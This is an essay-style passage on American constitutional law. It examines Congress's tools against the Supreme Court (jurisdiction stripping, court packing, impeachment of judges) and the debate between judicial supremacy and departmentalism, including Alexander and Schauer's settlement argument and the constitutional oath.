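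Some courts might not follow the Supreme Court's precedent, and the Court could no longer correct them. If the Court had never ruled on leaflets, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits could also disagree indefinitely, so the First Amendment would mean different things in Virginia and Oregon. If Congress closed the lower federal courts to these cases too, fifty state court systems would decide them. Congress also could not easily let federal courts fine Cole while forbidding them to consider his constitutional defence, because that would resemble the statute in *Klein*.

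Congress came close to this problem after 2002, when the Ninth Circuit held that public schools could not lead children in reciting the words "under God" in the Pledge of Allegiance. Angry members introduced bills to strip the federal courts of jurisdiction over cases about the Pledge. In 2004 the Supreme Court threw out the ruling because the father who had sued lacked standing. If Congress had by then removed only the Supreme Court's jurisdiction, the ruling could have remained binding in nine western states.

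### How many justices

The Constitution does not fix the size of the Supreme Court. Congress created six seats in 1789. In 1801 it voted to cut them to five at the next vacancy, but it repealed the cut before anyone left. It increased the number to seven in 1807, nine in 1837 and ten in 1863. In 1866 it provided for a reduction to seven as justices left, which kept Andrew Johnson from filling vacancies, and in 1869 it restored the number to nine.

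Federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", so most scholars agree that Congress cannot abolish a seat while a justice occupies it. Most also agree that Congress may add seats, even if its aim is to change the Court's decisions. Lampe reports a minority view that such a motive violates the separation of powers, and another that 150 years with nine justices have created a binding custom. In the 1950s two-thirds of the Senate approved an amendment to fix the number at nine, but a House committee shelved it. The amendment's supporters evidently thought the custom alone was not secure enough.

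### Roosevelt's formula

Franklin Roosevelt had no Supreme Court vacancies to fill in his first term, while the justices struck down much of his New Deal. He had considered defying the Court over the Gold Clause, but on 5 February 1937, three months after winning 46 of the 48 states, he asked Congress to add justices to the Court. The plan would have changed the Court's membership without disputing that its decisions were binding.

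Under the bill, the president could appoint an additional judge for every federal judge who had served at least ten years and had not left within six months of turning 70. It limited the Supreme Court to fifteen members. Six justices met the test that day:

| Justice | Age on 5 February 1937 | First joined the Court |
|---|---|---|
| Louis Brandeis | 80 | 1916 |
| Willis Van Devanter | 77 | 1911 |
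| James McReynolds | 75 | 1914 |
| George Sutherland | 74 | 1922 |
| Charles Evans Hughes | 74 | 1910 |
| Pierce Butler | 70 | 1923 |

Hughes had left the Court in 1916 and returned as chief justice in 1930, but the ten years of service did not have to be continuous. Roosevelt could enlarge the Court from nine to fifteen if all six stayed, and if any retired, he could fill the vacancy in the ordinary way.

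Six additional justices who reliably voted for the government would have turned a 5–4 defeat into a 10–5 victory, and a 6–3 defeat into a 9–6 victory. The government would still have lost 9–6 in cases the Court had decided unanimously against it, such as the 1935 case on Roosevelt's industrial codes.

### Why the Senate rejected it

Roosevelt first presented the plan as help for elderly judges with too much work. Hughes answered in a letter to a senator that the Court was up to date with its work and that more justices would slow it down. Roosevelt's argument was also weakened because Brandeis, the oldest justice, often voted to uphold New Deal laws. Roosevelt spoke more frankly in a radio address on 9 March, accusing the Court of acting "not as a judicial body, but as a policy-making body".

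The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 10–8 against the bill on 18 May, although Roosevelt's party controlled the committee. Its report, *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937), recommended that the bill not pass. According to the extracts in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *New Deal Legislation*, the committee objected that the bill would achieve none of its stated aims and that it "applies force to the judiciary". In the introduction to Teaching American History's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary*, the editor argues that Congress had never before changed the Court's size to change how it read the Constitution. That is doubtful, because a presidential commission concluded in 2021 that each of the nineteenth-century changes to the Court's size seemed to have had both institutional and political motives.

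Roosevelt's allies then offered a weaker version that would have added at most one justice a year for justices over 75. Their leader, Senator Joseph Robinson, died during the debate. On 22 July the Senate voted 70–20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it. In the House, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, senior members of the Judiciary Committee kept the plan in committee.

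### Whether the plan changed the Court's direction

By July the Court had begun upholding the laws Roosevelt wanted. On 29 March, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld a state minimum wage by five votes to four, less than a year after rejecting a similar law by the same margin. Justice Owen Roberts had changed sides, and people called his vote "the switch in time that saved nine", on the theory that he switched to protect the Court from Roosevelt.

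The dates rule out the simplest version of this theory. Roberts voted to uphold the law when the justices first voted on *Parrish* in December 1936, and Roosevelt did not reveal his plan until February 1937. Justice Harlan Stone was ill in December, so the justices split four to four and waited for him. Roberts later explained that the lawyers in the earlier case had not asked the Court to overrule the precedent against minimum wages.

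But Roberts knew in December that Roosevelt had just won an enormous victory, and people had been talking for years about curbing the Court. He also voted to uphold the federal labour law in April and unemployment insurance in May, when the plan was before the Senate. The plan didn't cause his vote in *Parrish*. It may have influenced the later votes, but he might have cast them anyway.

The Court's new direction and Justice Van Devanter's retirement helped defeat Roosevelt's plan by making it look unnecessary. Van Devanter announced his retirement on the day of the committee's vote, after Congress had improved justices' pensions. Although the bill failed, Roosevelt got the Court he wanted by filling ordinary vacancies, and by early 1940 he had appointed a majority of the nine justices.

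### How many bills, and whether justices notice

Political scientists call proposals to limit the courts' power *court-curbing bills*. In *Court-Curbing Periods in American History*, Nagel (1965) found 165 of them, excluding constitutional amendments, resolutions and bills aimed at a single decision. Nine, or about 5 per cent, passed Congress. Nearly 90 per cent of the bills were concentrated in seven periods, and in each period the sponsors belonged to a different party or faction from the one that dominated the Court.

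| Period | Bills | Bills that left committee | Did the Court retreat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802–04 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 1823–31 | 12 | 3 | Yes |
| 1858–69 | 22 | 11 | Yes |
| 1893–97 | 9 | 1 | No |
| 1922–24 | 11 | 2 | No |
| 1935–37 | 37 | 6 | Yes |
| Late 1950s | 53 | 2 | Partly |

The last column records what the Court did after an attack, but not its reasons. Nagel counts 1937 as a retreat, which is a fair description but cannot settle the argument about Roberts. In the late 1950s the Court retreated on free speech but not on segregation or criminal procedure.

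Tom Clark, in *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy*, tested the pattern on a later period, 1877 to 2006. He compared the number of court-curbing bills introduced each year, including proposed amendments, with the number of federal laws the Court struck down the following year. The Court tended to strike down fewer laws after years with more of these bills. It struck down 284 laws over the whole period, and his model predicts that it would have struck down 143 more if Congress had introduced no such bills.

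Clark argues that the bills can influence the justices without passing, because the justices treat them as information about public opinion. He drew this conclusion from interviews with three justices and ten former law clerks. One justice told him that members of the House "really have their finger on the pulse of the public". Officials may stop carrying out the decisions of a Court that loses public support, so the justices become more cautious. Clark reasons that a warning from the Court's ideological allies should carry more weight than one from its opponents, who would complain in any case.

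The evidence for that last point is weaker than the evidence for the main result. With 25 bills in a year, the estimated effect is −0.77 when the Court and Congress are on the same side and −0.57 when they are opposed. The second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it isn't clearly different from the first. The figure of 143 is also an estimate of what would have happened under different conditions. The Court's unpopularity might both prompt bills and make the Court cautious, without the bills themselves having much effect. In research published in 2011, Jeffrey Segal, Chad Westerland and Stefanie Lindquist did not find a consistent effect.

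Another problem with counting bills, as Catalano (2025) points out in *Measuring Court-Curbing*, is that it treats every bill as equally threatening, although judges told other researchers that they distinguish serious bills from gestures. A plan backed by a popular president, like Roosevelt's, matters more than a bill that never gets a hearing. Catalano proposes weighting bills against state courts by how much of the judiciary they target.

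### Remedies and money since 2025

Congress has limited judges' remedies before. Federal judges had often used injunctions against strikers, and in 1932 Congress restricted the use of injunctions in labour disputes. The Supreme Court upheld the restriction in 1938.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to limit universal injunctions by statute. Representative Darrell Issa's No Rogue Rulings Act, which the House passed 219–213 that April, would have confined most district court injunctions to the parties. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, according to The Washington Times (2025), would have let an order reach only the parties or the judge's own district. In a House debate in the Congressional Record (2025), a supporter of limits complained that a single district judge claimed the power to make something the law of the land, when the Supreme Court needs a majority of its nine justices to do so.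 The comparison ignores appeals, but the Supreme Court largely accepted the complaint about one judge's reach in *CASA* that June, which left Congress with much less reason to act.

Congress can't cut a sitting judge's salary, but it controls the rest of the courts' budget. In May 2025 the House approved a provision that would have stopped courts from spending money to enforce contempt orders when the judge had not required the plaintiff to post security, a deposit against the cost of a mistaken injunction. Judges often waive that deposit in suits against the government, so the provision could have made many existing injunctions nearly unenforceable, but the final law did not include it.

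### Impeaching judges for their rulings

The House can impeach a judge by a simple majority, but removal requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The main precedent is the 1804 impeachment of Justice Samuel Chase by Jefferson's party, partly for his conduct at the Sedition Act trial of James Callender. The party held more than two-thirds of the Senate, but no charge won enough votes to convict him. Since then Congress has generally treated corruption and crime as grounds for removal, and disagreement with a ruling as a matter for appeal. The House has impeached only 15 federal judges, according to the advocacy group Demand Justice.

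That restraint weakened in 2025. The Fulcrum (2025) counted House Republican resolutions to impeach six judges in the first 100 days of Trump's second term, compared with none in 2017 and 2018, when judges also often ruled against him. Roll Call's *Senate panel sets up hearing on impeachments of ‘rogue judges’* (2025) reports that the resolutions stalled because some Republicans did not want to break with the tradition. At the Senate hearing in January 2026, the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) testified that Trump himself had called for particular judges to be impeached.

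On the day of the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz urged the House to impeach Judges James Boasberg of Washington and Deborah Boardman of Maryland, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ted Cruz urges House to impeach Judges Boasberg and Boardman* (2026). Courthouse News Service reports that Boasberg was accused of authorising secrecy orders in an investigation involving senators' phone records, and Boardman of giving too light a sentence to a person convicted of trying to assassinate Justice Kavanaugh. Secrecy orders and sentences are judicial decisions that a party can ask a higher court to correct, but Republicans called both acts misconduct. In June 2026, an Atlanta judge faced a more traditional case for impeachment, based on allegations of having sex in chambers and lying to investigators, according to the Associated Press' *Impeachment sought against federal judge over alleged sex in chambers*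 (2026).

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so removing a judge would have required at least 14 votes from outside the party. An impeached judge could still face months of legal costs and publicity, and a judge who expects that may hesitate to rule against the president.

### Asking the courts to stay out

The executive can seek some of the same results without Congress by arguing that judges have no power to review its actions. Jacob Sullum, writing in Reason in August 2026, lists government arguments of this kind about tariffs, deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, National Guard deployments and Trump's plan for a White House ballroom. Sometimes the government argued that the courts had no role, and sometimes that they owed the president so much deference that he could hardly lose.

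Attorney General Bates made a similar argument for Lincoln in 1861. Making this argument respects the courts more than defying them does, because a judge decides whether to accept it. The Supreme Court ruled against Trump on tariffs anyway. But if a court accepts the argument, the president's reading of the law becomes final in practice on that subject, and he never has to defend that reading.

### After the November 2026 election

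Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress for two years but passed none of their members' major proposals to limit the courts. The law professor Aziz Huq said in Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) that the White House had done little to push Congress to respond to that term's rulings.

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The pending impeachment resolutions expire with the old Congress, and the new House majority is unlikely to revive them. According to the subheading of Zirin's (2026) opinion piece, *The District Courts Held the Line. The Supreme Court Didn’t*, the Supreme Court had nothing to fear from Congress for 25 years, but that is about to change.

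Legislation to add justices or remove jurisdiction looks premature. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will be unable to end a filibuster against such a bill. They could change the filibuster rule, but Trump could still veto the bill. Removing a justice would take 67 senators.

The larger change concerns vacancies, because the Senate confirms justices by a simple majority. If a justice leaves before 2029, Democrats can reject Trump's nominee or refuse to hold a vote, as Republicans did with Barack Obama's nominee in 2016. The Court would then have eight members until the Senate confirmed a replacement, without any change in the law. If Clark is right, Democrats could also influence the justices by introducing bills that have no chance of passing, although his reasoning implies that a mostly conservative Court would take a warning from Republicans more seriously.

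## Choosing one final interpreter for the sake of settlement

The case for deferring to the Court has so far depended on the act. A veto that contradicts a precedent takes nothing from Ben Cole, while a fine does. Two law professors have offered an argument that would cover every official act. By the 1990s, as Alexander and Schauer (1997), in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation*, observed, scholars and officials had largely stopped taking *Cooper v. Aaron* at face value. The two professors defended its claim anyway, without relying on the Court's reading of *Marbury*. Their argument runs roughly like this:

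1. People disagree about morals and politics but still have to act together. One of law's main functions is to settle what they will do.
2. A law can settle a dispute only if people follow it even when they think it is mistaken.
3. The Constitution is a settlement of this kind, and it lasts longer than a statute because it is harder to change.
4. Its wording is often unclear, so officials disagree about what it settled. If each acts on his own reading, the dispute reopens.
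5. A single interpreter can close the dispute, provided that other officials follow even the readings they think wrong.
6. The Supreme Court is the institution best suited to this task.
7. Other officials should therefore treat the Court's interpretations as they treat the Constitution itself.

Alexander and Schauer's reply to their critics, *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000), uses Bill Clinton as an example. Clinton accepted that the Twenty-second Amendment barred him from a third term, whatever he thought of the rule. By the same reasoning, they argue, he should have refused to sign any bill that plainly contradicted a recent unanimous ruling on free speech. Few supremacists go this far. Justice Kennedy wrote in *City of Boerne* that Congress has a duty to judge the Constitution's meaning for itself, but Alexander and Schauer dismiss the remark as a polite untruth.

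Officials could still criticise a ruling while following it, just as a driver can obey a 55 mph speed limit while arguing that it should be at least 70.

### Following a decision you think is wrong

A footballer whom the referee wrongly sends off has a good reason to stay on the pitch, because he committed no foul. He also has a reason to leave, because a match in which players obeyed only the decisions they agreed with would soon break down. His innocence is a *first-order reason*, which bears directly on what to do. The need to keep the match going is a *second-order reason*, a reason to set his innocence aside. It applies whether or not the referee was right, so philosophers also call it *content-independent*.

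Alexander and Schauer apply this idea to both the Constitution and the Court's interpretations of it. They argue that the Constitution gives officials a reason to set aside their own views about good policy, and that the Court's interpretations give them a reason to set aside their own views about the Constitution. Anyone who accepts the first demand, they argue, should find the second easier to accept. A departmentalist can answer that Americans never ratified the Court's mistakes as they did the Constitution.

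Alexander and Schauer reply that the Constitution is law today because Americans accept it, not because it was ratified in the 1780s. They accept their critics' evidence that neither the text nor the framers made the Court supreme. They point out that even if Article VI named the Court as final interpreter, someone would still have to decide what that clause meant. They also describe a constitution that appoints the two of them as supreme interpreters and takes effect once they sign it and announce the signing in a law journal. They did both, so it met all its own conditions, but nobody accepted it as law. Alexander and Schauer think Americans can make the rule in *Cooper* part of their constitution by accepting it, as they do the 1787 document.

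This is an answer to the historians, but it makes judicial supremacy only as strong as public acceptance of it. Presidents of both parties still choose justices who they hope will overturn decisions, and few people object. Americans therefore seem to accept something weaker than the seventh step.

### Two agencies on one trail

Suppose the leaflet law covers national forests as well as parks, and a trail crosses from a park into a forest. The Supreme Court has ruled for Ana Ruiz. The Forest Service stops fining people, but the director of the Park Service thinks the Court was wrong. He can follow the ruling or keep fining Cole in the park.

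Give each outcome an invented cost. If both agencies follow the Court and it was right, the cost is 0. If both follow it and it was wrong, a valid law goes unenforced along the whole trail, at a cost of 10. If the agencies act at odds, the cost is 6 whoever is right, because hikers can't tell which rule applies and the government has to fight lawsuits. Let *p* be the chance that the Court was wrong:

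Expected cost of following the Court = 10 × *p*

Cost of acting at odds = 6

Following the Court does less expected harm as long as *p* is below 0.6. The director should therefore defer even if he thinks the Court was slightly more likely wrong than right. The threshold is the harm from acting at odds divided by the harm from a shared mistake, so it depends on their relative size.

| Cost of a shared mistake | Cost of acting at odds | When the director should defer |
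|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | Always, even if he is certain the Court was wrong |
| 10 | 6 | Unless the chance that it was wrong is above 60% |
| 100 | 6 | Only if the chance that it was wrong is below 6% |

The director has so far trusted his own estimate of *p*. Suppose that over his career he meets 100 rulings, each of which he is 90 per cent sure is wrong, with costs of 10 and 6 as before. He expects deference to cost 900 in total and departure to cost 600, so he departs every time. If the Court was wrong in only 40 of the cases, deference would have cost 400, and he would have done better under a rule requiring him to defer however confident he was. If the Court was wrong in 90 of them, that rule would have cost him an extra 300.

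Alexander and Schauer defend a firm rule for this reason. In *Ducking Dred Scott*, Sherwin says such a rule is justified only if the benefits of general obedience exceed the harm from the errors that officials will obey, including errors the Court never corrects. No one has measured either the benefits or the harm.

The example also shows a gap in the argument, because the two agencies need a shared answer but would be just as well coordinated if they agreed with each other to keep fining people. *Nonjudicial Constitutional Interpretation, Authoritative Settlement, and a New Agenda for Research* (Peabody 1999) therefore separates three claims: that settlement is the most important constitutional value, that it requires a single interpreter, and that the interpreter should be the Court.

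### How much settlement is worth

Peabody accepts that settlement matters but objects to ranking it above everything else. Officials also have to interpret the Constitution to do their jobs. Senators must decide what "Advice and Consent" requires of them, and a president must decide what counts as one of the "extraordinary Occasions" on which he may call Congress into session. These examples don't count for much against a supremacist who asks for deference only after the Court has ruled, because the Court has seldom ruled on such matters.

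Other critics, including the law professor Mark Tushnet, fear that settlement would shut down public argument about the Constitution. Alexander and Schauer answer that people in Britain, New Zealand and Israel argue vigorously about abortion and criminal justice without a single written constitution. They compare law to a car's brakes, which aren't designed to maximise speed even though speed is good in a car. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a driver decides when to brake, and under their rule the Court would decide for everyone.

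### Why the Court and not Congress

Alexander and Schauer prefer the Court because they think its answers will last longer. Its nine members serve for life, follow precedent and are fairly insulated from politics. Critics say the Court changes its mind too often. Alexander and Schauer reply that the size of the changes matters as well as the number. A household voltage that constantly drifts between 108 and 112 is steadier for most purposes than one that stays near 110 for six days and jumps to 154 on the seventh. They suspect Congress would be more like the second, but admit that neither they nor their critics have tested this.

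One of their reasons, that the Court cannot choose its agenda as Congress can, is hard to accept, because they also report that in one recent term it gave full consideration to 94 cases and turned away 7,015. They use those figures to argue that the Court must exist to guide other officials, since it would be hopelessly inefficient at resolving disputes. The figures also show that it leaves most of the questions people bring to it unsettled. They concede that it guides badly, with too few clear rules and too many divided decisions that lack a majority opinion.

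Schauer later gave a better reason in *The Annoying Constitution*, which points out that constitutional limits often block good policies as well as bad ones. The legislative veto in *Chadha* looked like an efficient way for Congress to supervise agencies. In a 1984 case, a Florida judge had taken a white child away from a mixed-race household, probably in the sincere belief that neighbours' prejudice would make the child's life there harder. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not consider race. People who sincerely believe in a policy are poorly placed to notice that the Constitution forbids it, so Schauer would give that task to someone else. This is a strong argument for judicial review but a weaker one for judicial supremacy, because the justices can be just as attached to their own doctrines, and nobody outside the Court would be checking them.

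Kathawa, in *"We the People" Are the Last Word*, accepts that someone must have the final say and would give it to Congress, which is closer to the voters. Congress and the president could cancel a constitutional ruling by statute and restore the earlier law, but the judgment would still bind the parties to the case. Canada offers a partial model. Its legislatures can pass laws that override certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time, and they did so 16 times between 1982 and 2008. But the Canadian constitution expressly grants that power, while Kathawa has to infer the American power from popular sovereignty. Because the next Congress could undo the settlement, it would also be a poor substitute for the stability that Alexander and Schauer want.

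### When the Court changes its own answer

Critics also ask how the Court can settle anything if it may overrule itself. Hennen (2026), in *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, found that fewer than 1 per cent of the Court's cases have overturned an older decision. The figure was about 1 per cent over the past 20 terms, according to the Pew Research Center's accompanying chart. A Library of Congress list, cited in the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*, put the total at an estimated 232 cases between 1810 and 2020.

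These counts make precedent look safer than it is because they compare overrulings with all the Court's cases, and in most cases nobody asks the justices to overrule anything. They may also miss some overrulings. The Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) explains that an overruling sometimes has to be inferred from related cases, and the legal scholar Adam Feldman makes a similar point in *How the Supreme Court has quietly overturned precedent* (Rascoe, 2026). The Congressional Research Service finds it difficult to predict which decisions the Court will overrule, partly because the justices have never given a complete list of the factors they consider or explained how they weigh them.

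After Hennen's count appeared in April 2026, the Court overruled another major precedent. According to Constitutional Law Reporter, the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overturned a precedent that had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal since 1935. Trump had already broken the rule of deference by dismissing officials whom the precedent protected, and the Court then changed the law as he wanted.

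Alexander and Schauer consider three rules for how the Court should treat its own precedents. It could treat every past decision as permanent, which would leave amendment as the only way to correct a mistake. It could overrule any decision it now thinks wrong, which would settle too little. They tentatively prefer to let it overrule a decision only if the decision was both wrong and harmful. This gives the justices a freedom that Alexander and Schauer deny to presidents. The reason for the difference is that every official moves to the new rule together when the Court overrules a precedent, whereas if the Park Service rejected one on its own, two rules would apply on the same trail.

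Alexander and Schauer also quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly. But in a passage that the National Constitution Center also quotes, Brandeis made an exception for constitutional cases, because legislation can hardly ever correct the Court's mistakes in them. Alexander and Schauer know of this exception but think the Constitution's fixed rules count against it.

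The justices also disagree about judicial supremacy. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), three of them warned that overruling *Roe v. Wade*, which had recognized a right to abortion, "under fire" would damage the Court's legitimacy. In 2022 a majority overruled both decisions. Ullendorff (2023), in *Disagreement as Departmentalism or Judicial Supremacy in Stare Decisis*, argues that such disputes are about how much weight the Court should give to disagreement from the other branches. If that is right, the Court is itself divided over the question it is supposed to settle.

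### Errors too grave to obey

When the harm from a shared mistake is set at 100, officials do better to depart from the Court's interpretation, and *Dred Scott* is the usual example. Alexander and Schauer conceded in 1997 that Lincoln was right to resist it, because a greater wrong can override the duty to follow the Court. Sherwin objects that such a duty is only one consideration among others. A rule produces stability only if officials follow it whenever it applies, and every official who wants to disobey will think his own case is the exception.

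They answer that, because the Court and the official stand in different positions, the Court can be right to demand complete obedience and a conscientious official can still be morally right to refuse. The two claims are consistent, but they give the official little help in deciding whether to obey.

### Settlement by practice

Officials can also settle a constitutional question among themselves. In their 2025 conversation, Goldsmith and Whittington discuss presidential electors, whom the framers expected to use their own judgment. Almost from the start, electors instead pledged to support particular candidates, and Americans have voted on that understanding ever since, though the Constitution's text doesn't require such pledges. Such arrangements can last for generations because they work, or because parties and policies develop around them.

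Practice settles a constitutional question less firmly when someone breaks with it, because a court may then have to enforce it. Several electors voted against their pledges in 2016, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether states could punish them. It held in 2020 that they could, relying partly on the long practice of electors voting as they had pledged.

Whittington also explains that the Court has so much authority because most presidents want it to. A president who faces a divisive question can tell his supporters that he can't act and that they should complain to the unelected judges. The exceptions are what political scientists call *reconstructive presidents*, who come to power as an old political order is failing and try to replace it. Whittington counts Jefferson, Jackson, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt among them. Each found that the Court was still enforcing the old order's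 constitutional rules, and each claimed the right to interpret the Constitution for himself.

This is awkward for Alexander and Schauer. If judicial supremacy depends on acceptance, and presidents accept it because it is convenient, it will be weakest when a strong president has most to gain from rejecting it. Whittington thought it plausible, but not yet clear, that Trump was a reconstructive president. Trump is unusual because he took over the party that built the political order he is attacking. When he replaced his citizenship order in 2026, he still claimed to be following the Court's opinion.

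### Leaving it to the people

Under *popular constitutionalism*, the public has the final say. The historian and law professor Larry Kramer defined it in 2004 as the people's "active and ongoing control" over how officials interpret and enforce the Constitution. Departmentalism supports this control by producing open disagreement. If the president and the Court read the First Amendment differently, voters can respond by removing the president or electing people who will change the Court. Tushnet would let people outside the courts ignore judicial rulings as long as they pursue a reasonable reading of the Constitution's basic commitments.

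Elections settle such questions slowly and imprecisely, because a voter who cares about leaflets also cares about taxes. Kramer's history also includes rougher methods, such as mobs and juries that refused to convict. Abu El-Haj reports that the theory has provoked scholars but changed few minds about judicial supremacy, and that sceptics ask whether its supporters would like the public's Constitution once they saw it. The Black students at Central High had reason to share that doubt, because Governor Faubus could claim the support of Arkansas's voters and the mob outside the school was made up of ordinary citizens.

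### Settlement inside the courts

Walsh holds that the Supreme Court's precedents bind only other judges, a view he calls *judicial departmentalism*. He thinks the country can have much of the benefit of settlement without supremacy. A ruling that nobody disturbs for years will have much the same practical effect as it would under supremacy, though the Court can still overturn it. Walsh urges the justices to adopt judicial departmentalism in their own work.

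Alexander and Lawrence Solum had already argued that positions like this lead to judicial supremacy in practice. If the director keeps fining people, each of them can sue, and every court will follow the Supreme Court. Alexander and Solum call it "child's play" to turn almost any constitutional dispute between the branches into a lawsuit. Since the Court's reading will prevail after a great deal of expensive litigation, they argue, officials might as well follow it from the start.

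That is a good argument in Cole's case, because the director gains nothing lasting by fining him and Cole has to pay for a lawyer. But many disputes never become lawsuits, because no one has standing to sue or no one wants to, and in those disputes the Court's reading may never prevail. Nobody could easily challenge Trump's refusal to enforce the TikTok law, and Congress and the executive still use committee approvals decades after *Chadha*.

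### Where judges know less

Abu El-Haj would let other branches share in interpretation where judges have no special expertise, but only after the Court has failed to resolve a question over a series of cases. That condition fits the settlement argument well, because officials who then act on their own interpretation have no settlement to disturb. The Court would still rule first, and officials could not substitute their own interpretation merely because they thought a decision was wrong. She hopes sharing some questions would also lower the stakes of controlling the Court.

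Her test requires someone to decide when the Court has failed. In her own example, race and electoral districts, one member of Congress could say that *Louisiana v. Callais* finally answered the question, while another could say it was only the latest shift in a line of cases that has never answered it.

### Restraint on both sides

Richard Fallon doubts that any rule about final interpreters describes how the system works. In *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age*, he argues that judges have the last word only within limits that Congress, the president and the public will accept. He imagines a president who defies two court orders, one to stop making Muslims pass a screening that other travellers to the United States do not face, and one to invade Iran. The president gives the same departmentalist reason both times, but Fallon hopes that Congress would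 remove him from office for defying the first order and support him in defying the second.

In Fallon's view, the system depends on judges who stay within their legal authority and on presidents who normally obey them. Elections, impeachment and public criticism hold both to account, but only if enough people care more about the law than about winning. He thinks no arrangement of institutions can replace that commitment, so it is a mistake to rely on judicial supremacy.

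He is probably right, but his two cases are easy. In a dispute over bond hearings or disaster grants, Congress will divide along party lines and most voters will not be paying attention. An official who receives a court order then needs a rule to follow, and obeying the judgment is the only rule that most supremacists and departmentalists agree on.

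## Acting on an oath to the Constitution

An official who follows a Supreme Court opinion he thinks is wrong may help settle a dispute, but he may also feel he is breaking his word, because he swore to support the Constitution and not the Court. Andrew Jackson relied on his oath when he vetoed the Bank bill, and Paulsen relies on the president's oath to justify refusing a court's judgment.

### What officials swear

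Article II sets out the president's oath word for word. Article VI requires members of Congress, state legislators, and federal and state executive and judicial officers to be "bound by Oath or Affirmation, to support this Constitution", but leaves the wording to Congress. Congress wrote an oath in 1789, in the first law George Washington signed. *Promising the Constitution* (Re, 2016) quotes the versions now in force for federal officers, judges and state officers.

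| Who swears | Promise about the Constitution | Other promises |
|---|---|---|
| The president | To "preserve, protect and defend" it to the best of his ability | To execute the office faithfully |
| Members of Congress, civil servants and military officers | To "support and defend" it against all enemies | To have no "mental reservation or purpose of evasion", and to discharge the duties of the office faithfully |
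| Federal judges, in addition to the general federal oath | To perform their duties under the Constitution and laws | To do equal right to the poor and to the rich |
| State officers | To support it | None in the federal statute |
| Enlisted soldiers | To support and defend it against all enemies | To obey the president and their officers, according to regulations and military law |

None of these oaths names a final interpreter, and only enlisted soldiers promise to obey other people. Nor does any of them contain the words "as he understands it", which Jackson added when he described an officer's oath to support the Constitution. The judges' oath of 1789 came closest. As Gudridge quotes it in *The Office of the Oath*, judges promised to act according to the best of their "abilities and understanding", a phrase that the current version omits.

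The framers were mainly worried about loyalty. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Oath or Affirmation Clause*, Edmund Randolph of Virginia at first proposed an oath only for state officers, who had already sworn loyalty to their states. He feared that state judges would otherwise favour state law. The Constitutional Convention agreed by six votes to five, and later extended the oath to federal officers without dissent. This history supports requiring Arkansas to respect federal law, but it is little help in deciding between the president and the Supreme Court.

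### The argument and its weakest step

The argument from the oath runs as follows:

1. An officer swears to support the Constitution.
2. The Constitution is not the same thing as judges' opinions about it.
3. An officer who acts on an opinion he believes is mistaken therefore fails to support the Constitution.
4. He must act on his own reading instead.

A milder version of the argument, which Walsh associates with Lincoln and Meese, is only that an officer who follows his own reading of the Constitution does not break his oath.

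Balkin (2020), in *AMA*, defends the second step by arguing, much as Meese did against *Cooper*, that if officers swore to support the Constitution only as judges currently read it, no judge could vote to overrule a precedent. Balkin concludes that the oath may refer to the best interpretation of the Constitution. But he also thinks that "this Constitution" may mean a continuing legal and political institution, much as the Catholic Church has remained the same institution since the year 200 despite many changes. On that reading, an officer promises loyalty to the institution and takes no position on how to interpret it.

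The Constitution is different from opinions about it, but it does not follow that officials have a duty to act on their own reading. Balkin points out that someone who has sworn to defend the best interpretation may still pursue it only in ways his office allows. A judge has to work within precedent and persuade colleagues, and an executive officer has to obey judgments against him. These limits may be part of the best interpretation, or they may be background rules that everyone takes for granted when swearing the oath, just as a surgeon's promise to do everything she can for a patient is understood not to include stealing a kidney.

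The wording of the oath suggests that it gives an officer who trusts only his own reading of the Constitution a better reason to refuse to punish someone than to insist on doing so, though this is an inference rather than settled doctrine. Suppose the Supreme Court has upheld the leaflet law, but the director of the Park Service thinks it violates the First Amendment. If he fines Ben Cole, he does something he believes the Constitution forbids. Now suppose the Court has ruled for Ana Ruiz, but the director thinks the law is valid. On his reading, the First Amendment lets Congress punish Cole but does not require it, so he does not violate the amendment by leaving Cole alone. He could still argue that leaving Cole alone neglects his duty to carry out the laws.

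### Marshall's use of the oath, and Gibson's answer

In *Marbury*, Marshall used the oath to defend judicial review. He asked why the Constitution would make judges swear to support it if they had to ignore it when deciding cases. Forcing them to help violate what they had sworn to support would be "worse than solemn mockery", he wrote.

In 1962 the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel objected that every other officer swears to support the Constitution too. As Gudridge recounts, Bickel called the oath perhaps the strongest textual argument against Marshall. He thought its language fitted departmentalism better than the idea that everyone swears to support the Constitution as judges read it. This is a strong objection to using *Marbury* to establish judicial supremacy, but a weaker one to judicial review, which covers only a judge's own cases.

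Justice John Bannister Gibson of Pennsylvania had raised the same objection in *Eakin v. Raub* (1825). James Eakin had sued Daniel Raub to recover property, and Raub answered that the suit was too late under a state statute, which Eakin asked the state's supreme court to hold unconstitutional. Chief Justice William Tilghman wrote that a judge who is convinced "beyond doubt" that a law violates the constitution is bound by his oath to declare it void. But he found that Pennsylvania law allowed the suit anyway, so he did not need that power to decide the case.

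Gibson, who dissented, was the only state judge of the period who tried to refute *Marbury*, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Eakin v. Raub* (2013). The Christian Post's *The importance of constitutional oaths of office* quotes his answer to Marshall's point about oaths. Gibson wrote that every officer takes the oath, and that it serves more to test a man's political principles than to bind him in his work. He noted that even a recorder of deeds swears it, although his job has nothing to do with the Constitution. Gibson added that even if the oath does govern official conduct, it covers only the officer's existing duties, so it does not authorize a judge to rule on the legislature's authority if that is not already part of his job.

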